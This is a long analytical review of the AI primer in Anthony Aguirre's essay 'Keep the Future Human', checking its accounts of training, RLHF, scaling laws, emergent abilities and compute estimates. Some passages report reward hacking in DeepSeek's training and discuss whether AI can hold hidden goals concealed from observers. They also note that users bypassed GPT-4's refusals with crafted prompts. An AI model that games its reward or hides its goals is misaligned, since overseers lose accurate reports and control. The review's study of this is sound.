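# How "Keep the Future Human" explains the building and scaling of modern AI, and how well the explanation holds up

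## What is the primer, and what does it teach?

*Keep the Future Human*, published on 5 March 2025, is a 62-page essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre on how far people should go in building artificial intelligence. Its second and third chapters are a primer of a few pages that explains to general readers how modern AI works. They cover what a neural network is, how developers train one, and how much computation they need to train and run it. The rest of the essay draws on the primer.

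Aguirre argues that governments should prevent anyone from building AGI, by which he means AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence and does nearly all human cognitive work at expert level or above. He thinks the case for preventing superintelligence, which would outperform even large groups of human experts, is stronger still. He wants developers to instead build powerful, trustworthy tools that extend what people can do and leave them in charge.

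The author, Anthony Aguirre, is a physicist, not a machine learning researcher. According to the Future of Life Institute's profile, *Anthony Aguirre*, he holds a chair in the physics of information at the University of California, Santa Cruz, has done research in cosmology, gravitation and statistical mechanics, and co-created the forecasting platform Metaculus. The institute's *Our people* page lists him as its President and CEO, and Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) also called him CEO in September 2026. He was Executive Director when the essay came out, the title his host used in the institute's podcast *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025), and the biography on his profile page still uses that title.

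The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, is an advocacy body. *Our mission* lists policy development and advocacy first among its activities. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the institute is a non-profit funded by an endowment, most of which came from a 2021 gift by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, and it takes no donations from AI companies. Its people page lists 38 staff, 20 of whom work on policy, including a Compute Security and Governance Lead.

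Aguirre (2025), in *Acknowledgements*, says the essay is his own opinion and not the institute's official position, though he adds that the two are compatible. He thanks ten people for comments on the manuscript, at least seven of whom are on the institute's staff or board. He also used Claude and ChatGPT for some editing and for red-teaming, which means attacking the draft to find weak points. The primer may well be accurate, but readers have reason to check it, because it is the background section of an advocate's case and most of the readers he credits were colleagues.

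The proposal is older than the primer. Aguirre posted the first version of the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 15 November 2023 and revised it in January and September 2024. The fourth version, of 7 March 2025, is the present essay, which he describes there as a "total rewrite and major expansion" of "Close the Gates". In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) already asked for an indefinite hard limit on the computation used to train a neural network, and for a limit on how fast such a network runs. Right after the introduction, he gave a figure of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), which he thought might mark the line between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. In the rewrite he put two explanatory chapters before the argument, so that readers would know what these operations were before reading that the law should limit them.

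### The basic vocabulary

A *neural network* is a mathematical structure that turns one set of numbers into another through a very large number of simple steps. In a typical step the computer multiplies each incoming number by a stored number, adds up the products and passes the result on. The stored numbers are the network's *weights*, also called parameters. A large model has billions or even trillions of them, and the training process sets their values.

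A language model reads and produces text in units called *tokens*, which are often words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The *loss* measures how inaccurate the prediction was. In the usual formula, the loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a high loss.

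*Training* means repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the loss falls. *Inference* means running the trained network to get an output, without changing the weights. A company trains a model at great expense, then runs inference every time someone asks the model a question.

*Compute* is the amount of computation that either activity takes. It is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers at a given precision. Multiplying three inputs by three weights and adding the products takes three multiplications and two additions, or five FLOP. *FLOP/s*, or operations per second, is easy to confuse with FLOP, but it measures speed. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take more than 300 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, while ten thousand such machines, working together without loss, would take about twelve days.

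### Chapter 2: learning, generality and control

Chapter 2, *Need-to-knows about AI neural networks*, opens by contrasting learning with programming. A conventional program is a list of instructions, whereas Aguirre defines an AI system as one that learns from data or experience to do a task without explicit instructions. Developers train it by changing its weights a little at a time to improve a numerical score. A footnote uses image recognition as an example. The network outputs a probability for each possible label, the score depends on the probability of the correct one, and training adjusts the weights to raise that probability. Another footnote explains in two sentences how the training algorithm finds the right adjustments. Aguirre thinks such details matter much less than the choice of score and the abilities that result.

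Aguirre then distinguishes narrow AI from general AI. Developers train a narrow system for one or a few tasks, such as chess, and have to retrain it for anything else. He writes that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, they could probably devise a way to score performance and train a system that beats people at it. A general-purpose system such as ChatGPT handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for, and can pick up new ones in use. Aguirre counts language models as general, though some people call them narrow because they are trained to predict words. He argues that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that training on this one task produces a surprisingly general system, and that the people who give feedback on its answers pass on some of their own generality.

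The essay's argument relies more on the pages about unpredictability. Aguirre separates a system's scope (the domains in which it works), its behavior (the sorts of things it does) and its results (the actual outputs). A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but its scope and behavior are predictable because it only plays chess. With general-purpose AI, all three can be unpredictable. His example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained to generate text but which developed many abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended. He attributes this to the training text, which contains the products of many different tasks, so a model has to learn something about those tasks to predict the text.

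In a footnote, Aguirre gives several reasons for the unpredictability, some stronger than others. Theorems establish that, in the general case, nobody can tell what an algorithm will do without running it. Outputs also contain randomness, so the same question may get different answers. And training can produce abilities that nobody expected, which he considers the most important point for safety. He concludes that AI systems, as developers now make them, are unpredictable "in practice and even in principle". The theorems don't establish this, because they rule out only a general method that works for every possible program. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, and Aguirre himself says that developers could in principle build AI with guaranteed limits on its behavior. Developers can also turn down much of the randomness. The best evidence for his view is the unexpected abilities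 that people have observed in trained systems.

Aguirre next explains that many AI systems are passive, meaning they provide information and the user acts on it. An *agent* takes actions itself, and the less outside input or oversight it needs, the more autonomous it is. Its goals can come from training, as when a Go program plays to win, or from the user who sets a task. A system can also form its own goals that are only very indirectly connected with its training, and Aguirre calls the common claim that it can't "absolute nonsense". He says current models seldom do this because developers train them not to, and that developers could just as easily train them to do it.

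The last topic is *alignment*, the question of whether AI systems will do what we want. The answer depends largely on who "we" are. An obedient system serves its user, while one he calls sovereign follows its own goals and constraints but acts broadly in humanity's interest. He places between them a system that mostly obeys but refuses to harm others or break the law. He argues that to align any of these systems, developers have to understand what people want, get the system to act on it consistently, and make the system care about those wants. He compares a system that only behaves as if it cares to an employee who follows every order but has no commitment to the organization.

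"Keep the Future Human" explains in a footnote that, by "care", it means people have strong enough reason to rely on a system's values that they could stake their lives on them. This doesn't require the system to have emotions or be sentient. It is hard to get enough evidence for such reliance, because a system's good behavior under observation doesn't establish what it would do elsewhere. The point is reasonable, but it is also the first step in the essay's later argument that people will lose control of AGI, so the primer is already partly persuasive by the end of chapter 2.

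### Chapter 3: computation and what developers build around a model

The third chapter, Aguirre's *Key aspects of how modern general AI systems are made*, is about computation. Aguirre estimates that training the leading models of the time took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and that 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is enough for such a model to process text at human speed.

He then compares a bare model to a person who has to produce words at a fixed rate, without stopping to think and without any tools. Most of the middle of the chapter describes how developers lift those restrictions. They give the model *tools*, such as web search or the ability to run programs. They write *scaffolding*, software that connects the inputs and outputs of neural networks so that, for example, one copy of a model can check the work of another. In a more elaborate example from a footnote, a system drafts several solutions to a mathematics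 problem, a second copy checks each of them, and a third combines the results into a clear explanation. With *chain-of-thought* techniques, the model works through a problem at length, perhaps by several routes, before answering. Developers can also retrain a model to use these additions better. Aguirre calls the products composite systems.

Aguirre's examples, from the winter of 2024–25, are OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. Developers have since replaced these models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, he reports scores of 56% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered without long reasoning, 78% for o1 and 88% for o3, compared with an average of 70% for human experts. These large gains don't show how much longer thinking helped on its own, because o1 and o3 were also trained differently. Aguirre acknowledges this, crediting both the technique and the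 training of models that work well with it.

The chapter ends with the effects of more computation. For a given design, more training compute reliably improves clearly defined measures of performance. Its effect on looser, more general abilities is harder to predict, but Aguirre thinks it almost certain that larger models with more training will have new and better ones. More compute at inference also helps, because it lets an existing model "think harder and longer" about a problem, though much more slowly. A footnote adds that better data or algorithms can reduce the computation a developer needs. This belonged in the main text, because it matters a good deal for any policy based on counting FLOP.

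### What the chapters leave out

Neither chapter has an equation. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, appears only in a footnote. Both chapters mention human feedback, once as thousands of people giving the model a reward signal and once as training that reinforces human preferences. Neither uses the term reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method's usual name in the technical literature.

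The primer also leaves out "scaling laws", the fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its data. They are the main technical basis for the statement that more training compute reliably brings improvement. The essay's executive summary mentions them, but the two chapters do not. In the 2024 version, Aguirre supported almost the same statement about compute with a reference to a paper on observational scaling laws by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto. The primer gives no reference for the statement.

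The chapters also cover hardware only briefly. Aguirre notes that AI hardware's performance can vary tenfold with the precision of the arithmetic and the design of the computer, and he cites a brochure from the chipmaker Nvidia for one estimate, but he does not describe the chips or say who makes and owns them. This omission matters little to someone who only wants to know what a language model is. It matters more in an essay that goes on to propose limits on computation, because a government would have to find the machines to enforce those limits.

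The primer prepares readers for that proposal. The contents page of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* presents chapters 2 to 5 as background and chapters 8 and 9 as a concrete plan to keep AGI from being built. In the last sentence of chapter 3, Aguirre writes that computation and the possibility of composite systems "will prove crucial to both preventing uncontrollable ...". He later proposes limits in the units that chapter 3 introduces, FLOP for the total computation used in training and FLOP/s for the speed at which a system runs.

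## Does the primer explain correctly how AI systems are trained?

Aguirre describes the basic mechanism of training correctly, apart from one harmless slip. He is less reliable on what the later stages of training contribute, and his evidence doesn't fully support his claim that AI is unpredictable in principle.

### One step of training

In one sentence and a footnote, Aguirre describes an algorithm that looks for a local maximum of "a numerical score (a.k.a. 'loss')" by checking how the score changes as the weights change. The usual name for the procedure is *gradient descent*. For each weight, the computer works out a slope, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small distance against its slope:

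new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The *learning rate* is a small number that the developers choose. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) compares the process to finding the lowest ground in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again.

A network with two inputs, 1 and 2, and two weights, both equal to 1, outputs 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. If the right answer is 5, the output is 2 too low, and a common loss, half the squared error, is also 2. For this loss, the slope for each weight is minus the shortfall times the weight's input, which gives −2 and −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 1.2 and 1.4, the output rises to 4, and the loss falls to 0.5. The second weight changes twice as much because the output depends on it twice as much. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights would instead become 2 and 3, the output would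 rise to 8, and the loss would rise from 2 to 4.5. This is why training takes a very large number of small steps.

Developers do the same with billions of weights. An algorithm called backpropagation works backward from the error and finds all the slopes in one pass, so developers don't try out each tweak separately, though a reader of the footnote might think they do.

Training minimizes a loss, so Aguirre's "local maximum" should strictly be a "local minimum". The error is harmless because reversing the sign of the loss turns it into a score to maximize, and the changes to the weights are the same either way. In the step above, that score rose from −2 to −0.5. Aguirre is right to say "local", because gradient descent stops where no small change to the weights helps, and there may be a better set of weights elsewhere.

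More importantly, the primer leaves out testing on new data. A network can do well in training by memorizing its examples, so developers hold some data back to test it on examples it wasn't trained on. A network can also learn the wrong pattern. In Hanada's example, several photographs of huskies have snow in the background, so the network may learn to identify dogs by the snow.

### Pretraining and human feedback

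The primer explains the stages of training most clearly in a footnote, where Aguirre writes that developers first train models to predict tokens in massive datasets and then refine them through reinforcement learning. This is correct but incomplete. The first stage, *pretraining*, gives the model broad knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models take in billions or trillions of examples at this stage. Developers usually then *fine-tune* the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, a step Aguirre's summary leaves out. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model produces answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely.

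The classic description of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in a general assistant is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The OpenAI researchers started from GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion weights. About 40 hired contractors first wrote examples of good answers for fine-tuning, then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the *reward model*, to score answers. The difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer one over the other. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Finally, the researchers adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started,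 because a model that optimizes too hard can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

Aguirre writes that this kind of training effectively represents "thousands of people giving the model a reward signal", which leaves out how much of the judging is done by machines. For InstructGPT the number of people was about 40, and they did not reward the model directly. During the reinforcement learning, the reward model scored answers to some 31,000 requests without any human labels. Later developers also used models in place of some of the people. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes using GPT-4 itself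 to judge, by rules that people had written, whether answers refused the right requests. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, picked the better answer in each pair. Companies may well have employed thousands of raters for some products, and Aguirre does say "effectively".

He next claims that the model "inherits significant generality from the people giving this feedback". The evidence suggests that the generality comes mostly from pretraining. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of a range of human exams, and its average score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. The pretrained model also scored 86.4% on MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. Human feedback at first made InstructGPT worse at some standard tasks, including translation, and the researchers recovered much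 of the loss by mixing pretraining text back into the training.

Feedback does make a model's abilities easier to use. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and follow instructions in languages other than English, although more than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 could already do such tasks, but only with careful prompting. So feedback trained the model to apply its abilities on request, but it already had most of them. Aguirre explains these abilities better earlier in the same footnote, where he says that predicting text well requires many different capabilities.

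### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without human judgment, because a computer can check the final answer or run the code. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, entirely in this way after pretraining. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and simple rules gave one reward for a correct result and another for the required format. The algorithm then subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Leaving format aside, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct and each of those earns 1 point, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer gets about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

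R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, though nobody had shown it examples of such reasoning.

Aguirre's chapter 3 covers this stage briefly, mentioning extra training that reinforces "human preferences and good task performance". The part about task performance has held up well. His account of R1 is weaker. He presents the new reasoning models mainly as a result of prompting a model to reason step by step, then using the results in retraining. In R1-Zero, the reasoning came from reinforcement learning, and the prompt was little more than an instruction to think before answering.

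When Aguirre was writing, this stage took a small part of the computation. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning ran for about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, the processors used for AI, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reports 2.8 million GPU-hours for training DeepSeek-V3, whose pretrained version was R1-Zero's starting point. The reinforcement learning therefore took less than 4% as many GPU-hours. The news site The Decoder, reporting on an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, put typical reasoning stages at 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, when the largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶.

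The share has probably grown since. In the experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. These models are tiny by commercial standards, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger ones. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), reinforcement learning was the most expensive stage after pretraining for the reasoning models studied, largely because a model has to generate many long answers to learn from. Digital Applied, a marketing firm, writes that the software company Cursor used more compute on the later training of its coding model Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining the base model. This secondhand report covers only one specialized product, but it shows how far the balance may have shifted toward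 later training.

Pretraining still affects how well a model does after reinforcement learning. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the pretraining loss of Cursor's next model improved the results of reinforcement learning. In the experiments in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), the better a model did on mathematics problems before reinforcement learning, the better it generally did afterward. Its scores on six tests outside mathematics barely changed, which is further evidence that a model's breadth comes mainly from pretraining.

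### Is AI unpredictable "even in principle"?

Aguirre's main example is GPT-4, which he says "was trained just to generate text accurately" but turned out to have unforeseen abilities. The quoted claim is true of the pretrained model, which OpenAI trained to predict the next token, but not of the model people used, which OpenAI had also fine-tuned with RLHF. Aguirre himself describes such systems in footnote 9 as "extensively trained by reinforcement learning". His argument still holds, because the pretrained model did about as well as the fine-tuned one on exams for which OpenAI had done no specific training.

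The second part is partly right. OpenAI used much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's final loss and its success rate on a set of programming problems, but acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. On one test, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Neither example bears on what is possible in principle. Aguirre relies on theorems about algorithms for that. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Henry Rice later extended the result to almost any question about what programs compute. As the first section noted, these theorems don't rule out proofs about particular programs. They also apply to ordinary software as much as to AI, so they can't support the contrast Aguirre draws between the two. And they concern idealized programs with no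 limit on memory or running time. A language model computes each token in a fixed number of steps, and developers cap the length of its answers, so anyone with a copy can find out what it will do with a given input by running it. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all in practice, but this doesn't make it impossible in principle.

Randomness is an even weaker argument, because it is partly a setting. Software picks each token according to the model's probabilities, which developers can adjust with a number called the *temperature*. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, the more likely one rises to about 88% at 0.7 and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. DeepSeek-AI used 1 in the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning and 0.7 in the second, where higher values had made the text incoherent. Even at zero, small rounding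 differences between runs can change an answer. But we can learn little from this kind of randomness about the range of things a system can do, since a process can be random and still have only a few possible outcomes, as a die roll does.

Aguirre could give up the theorems and the randomness and still have a good reply. Engineers can usually tell what conventional software will do because someone wrote each part for a purpose and can check it against that purpose. Nobody writes a network's weights. Training only requires that they do well on the training examples, and many different sets of weights can do that while behaving differently elsewhere, as a network that has learned "snow means dog" would. Nor can anyone reliably tell from a large model's weights what it will do in a new situation. On this reading, "in principle" means that the current way of making AI gives developers no general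 basis for predicting what it will do. This claim is defensible and fits Aguirre's concession that AI with guaranteed limits is possible. R1-Zero gives it some support, since its developers hoped that reinforcement learning would produce new ways of reasoning but didn't choose which ones. However, the claim is about the present state of the science, and better methods could make it false.

### Goals and alignment

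Aguirre calls the statement that AI can't have its own goals "absolute nonsense" without citing anything. He says it is easy to produce examples of AI with goals that nobody gave it and that are "known only to itself", but he doesn't describe any.

If a goal means a conscious desire, the question is open, and "nonsense" is the wrong word for a position that many thoughtful people hold. But Aguirre seems to mean only a result that a system's behavior steadily tends toward, and training can certainly give a system goals of that kind that its developers didn't choose. DeepSeek-AI found that longer training on its preference-based reward could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to raise its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The company therefore used that reward only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps.

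This is enough to refute a flat denial, but not to establish Aguirre's stronger statement. The developers noticed the reward hacking, so it was not hidden. It may also have been a collection of habits that happened to earn reward, rather than an aim the model would pursue by other means if those habits stopped working. To establish a hidden goal, Aguirre needed to cite an experiment showing that a model keeps working toward the same result in varied situations and conceals this from the people observing it.

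He adds that developers train such goals out of current models and could just as easily train them in. The first claim is plausible, since developers do use training to remove unwanted behavior. For example, R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek-AI trained R1 with a reward for sticking to one language, which made its performance slightly worse. But training doesn't always remove a behavior completely. OpenAI cut GPT-4's tendency to answer forbidden requests by 82% compared with GPT-3.5, but users could still get around the refusals with specially written prompts. The claim that training goals in would be just as easy is a guess.

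The chapter ends with the claim that alignment is "a fundamental aspect of their architecture" and not just a feature that developers "tack on". In machine learning, *architecture* means the design of the network: what its layers compute and how they connect. Alignment is mostly not part of that design. InstructGPT had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in its fine-tuning. OpenAI did add the alignment training afterward, using less than 2% as much compute as it had used to train GPT-3.

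Aguirre probably uses the word loosely, to say that developers should think about alignment from the start. That is reasonable advice, because pretraining also shapes how a model behaves. But a reader who takes him literally will conclude that a network's design determines whether it is aligned. His footnote on goals suggests otherwise, because if developers can train goals into or out of a model, they can change its alignment without changing its architecture.

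## Are the primer's claims about scaling and its figures for computation right?

Aguirre's training figures are sound, and so is most of what he writes about scaling. His two estimates of the speed needed to run a model are much too high, one by a factor of about a thousand.

### How much computation does training take?

Aguirre puts the computation used to train the leading models at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-4's at about 2 × 10²⁵. We can check the GPT-4 figure against leaked details of OpenAI's hardware, which suggest that the company used around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 has a rated speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so at full speed these chips would perform about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days. Chips often reach 30–50% of their rated speed in training, as Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT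 use?* (2025) notes. At that rate, the total would be 1.9 to 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is consistent with Aguirre's figure.

His comparison with human effort also holds. He writes that if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without stopping, it would take "around a billion years" to match a training run. Eight billion people would do 1.6 billion calculations a second, and would need about 200 million years to do 10²⁵ calculations and 2 billion years to do 10²⁶.

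The top of his range was just becoming outdated. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a few weeks before the essay. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out the same month, but Anthropic said it was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model (Willison, 2025).

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is that of Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2025 and would now be between 4 × 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷.

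No developer has confirmed a run above 10²⁷, but companies usually keep these figures secret, so one may have happened anyway. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) guesses that a run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Such a run would take at least 200,000 GPUs, according to an estimate in Transformer. Transformer also describes the arguments that the slowdown in pretraining is temporary. On this view, companies had to wait for new data centers and meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

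Many leading models still fall within Aguirre's range or below it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

### What do scaling laws predict?

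The scaling laws behind Aguirre's claim that more training compute "can be reliably translated" into better results start from a rough formula for the compute C that training takes:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to find the slopes. That makes about six operations per parameter per token. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N includes only the ones used.

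Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes at DeepMind and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's limited size and the limited amount of data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

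The researchers' own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 for it (1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, with each term rounded). With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, training takes 100 times the compute, which is within Aguirre's range, and the predicted loss falls to 1.81. This halves the part of the loss above 1.69, which is the only part developers can reduce, though the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises only from about 14% to 16%.

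Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later corrected the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered the data from the original paper's graphs and found that the published values matched them poorly. Their fit has E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. In the same example, it predicts a fall from 1.97 to 1.89, which is about 30% smaller than the fall predicted by the original formula. The general relationship still held, so "reliably" is fair, but the size of the predicted gain depends on the fit.

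The formula also assumes that every token is new to the model. The larger model in the example needs 14 trillion tokens, and another such step would need 140 trillion. Aguirre writes that the training data already include a large fraction of the quality text ever written. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, add a penalty for overfitting to the formula. The penalty is zero if the model sees each token once and grows as developers repeat the data. With suitable settings, they could keep lowering the loss on a fixed dataset by using more compute, whereas with earlier recipes more compute raised the loss. So even with a well-defined measure, extra compute may help only if developers also change their methods.

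### Can anyone predict which abilities will appear?

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but you can't work out from a lower loss which tasks the model will be able to do. Aguirre allows for this in chapter 3, where he is "almost certain" that new abilities will appear, but not which ones. He is less careful in the executive summary, where he writes that scaling laws "connect computational input to AI capability".

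Researchers disagree about how sudden new abilities are. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 models could do almost no arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when their accuracy jumped.

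Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets no credit unless all five digits are right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 80% per digit the figure is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden leap. When the three researchers gave partial credit, the jumps largely turned into smooth curves.

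This explains many of the jumps, but the all-or-nothing score may still be the one that matters in practice, since someone who needs a correct sum has no use for four correct digits out of five. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, also found tasks on which models performed near chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring.

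Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, whose paper on observational scaling laws Aguirre cited in his 2024 version, are more optimistic about prediction than he is. They found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed an S-shaped curve, which they could forecast from smaller models. But researchers can draw such a curve only if they already have a test for the ability, and forecasting the score on a known test is easier than foreseeing an ability that nobody has thought to test.

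Evidence from 2026 supports Aguirre on this point. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them on its own computer code, so the values, around 0.9, aren't comparable with those in the Chinchilla example. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.7. He adds that he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026, *OpenAI Shares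 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

"Almost certain" is also reasonable, as long as the rest of the training stays the same. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of an analysis by Anthropic, gives the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

| Model | Trained to reason at length? | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
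| GPT-4o | No | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Yes | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, as Aguirre would expect. But o1 had about the same loss as GPT-4o and scored 15.5 points higher. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from this later training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

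Performance on a single task can also go against the general trend, as it did on Hindsight Neglect before GPT-4, so Aguirre's claim is safer for a model's overall ability than for any one skill.

### How much does longer reasoning help?

Aguirre was right to include computation at inference alongside computation in training. In Epoch AI's capability index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Part of this gap may again come from differences in training.

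A test of OpenAI's o3 shows the effect of extra compute more clearly, because it compares one model at two levels of compute. The test used ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles when it made 6 attempts at each, and 87.5% when it made 1,024. The second setting used about 172 times as much compute and roughly halved the number of failures.

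Aguirre describes the extra compute as letting a system "think harder and longer". In this test, though, the model mainly made more attempts at each puzzle, and it produced about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings. Answers took only about ten times longer, 13.8 minutes per puzzle instead of 1.3, presumably because many attempts ran at the same time. The added time is therefore smaller than a reader of the primer might expect, although the financial cost is very large.

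### The figure for human speed is about a thousand times too high

Aguirre derives his estimate for processing text at human speed, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, in a footnote. He says the original GPT-4 needed 560 trillion operations (560 TFLOP) per token, and multiplies this by 7 tokens a second to get about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Seven tokens a second is reasonable, since at 0.75 words per token it comes to about 315 words a minute, somewhat faster than most people read.

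The figure of 560 TFLOP per token is almost certainly wrong. A model performs about 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate a token, and GPT-4 had about 280 billion active parameters, according to leaked figures. It would need about 560 billion FLOP per token, or 0.56 TFLOP. At 7 tokens a second, this is about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Since the digits match, someone probably wrote "tera" (trillion) instead of "giga" (billion). Aguirre may have copied the error from 2023 summaries of the leak, which also gave 560 TFLOP.

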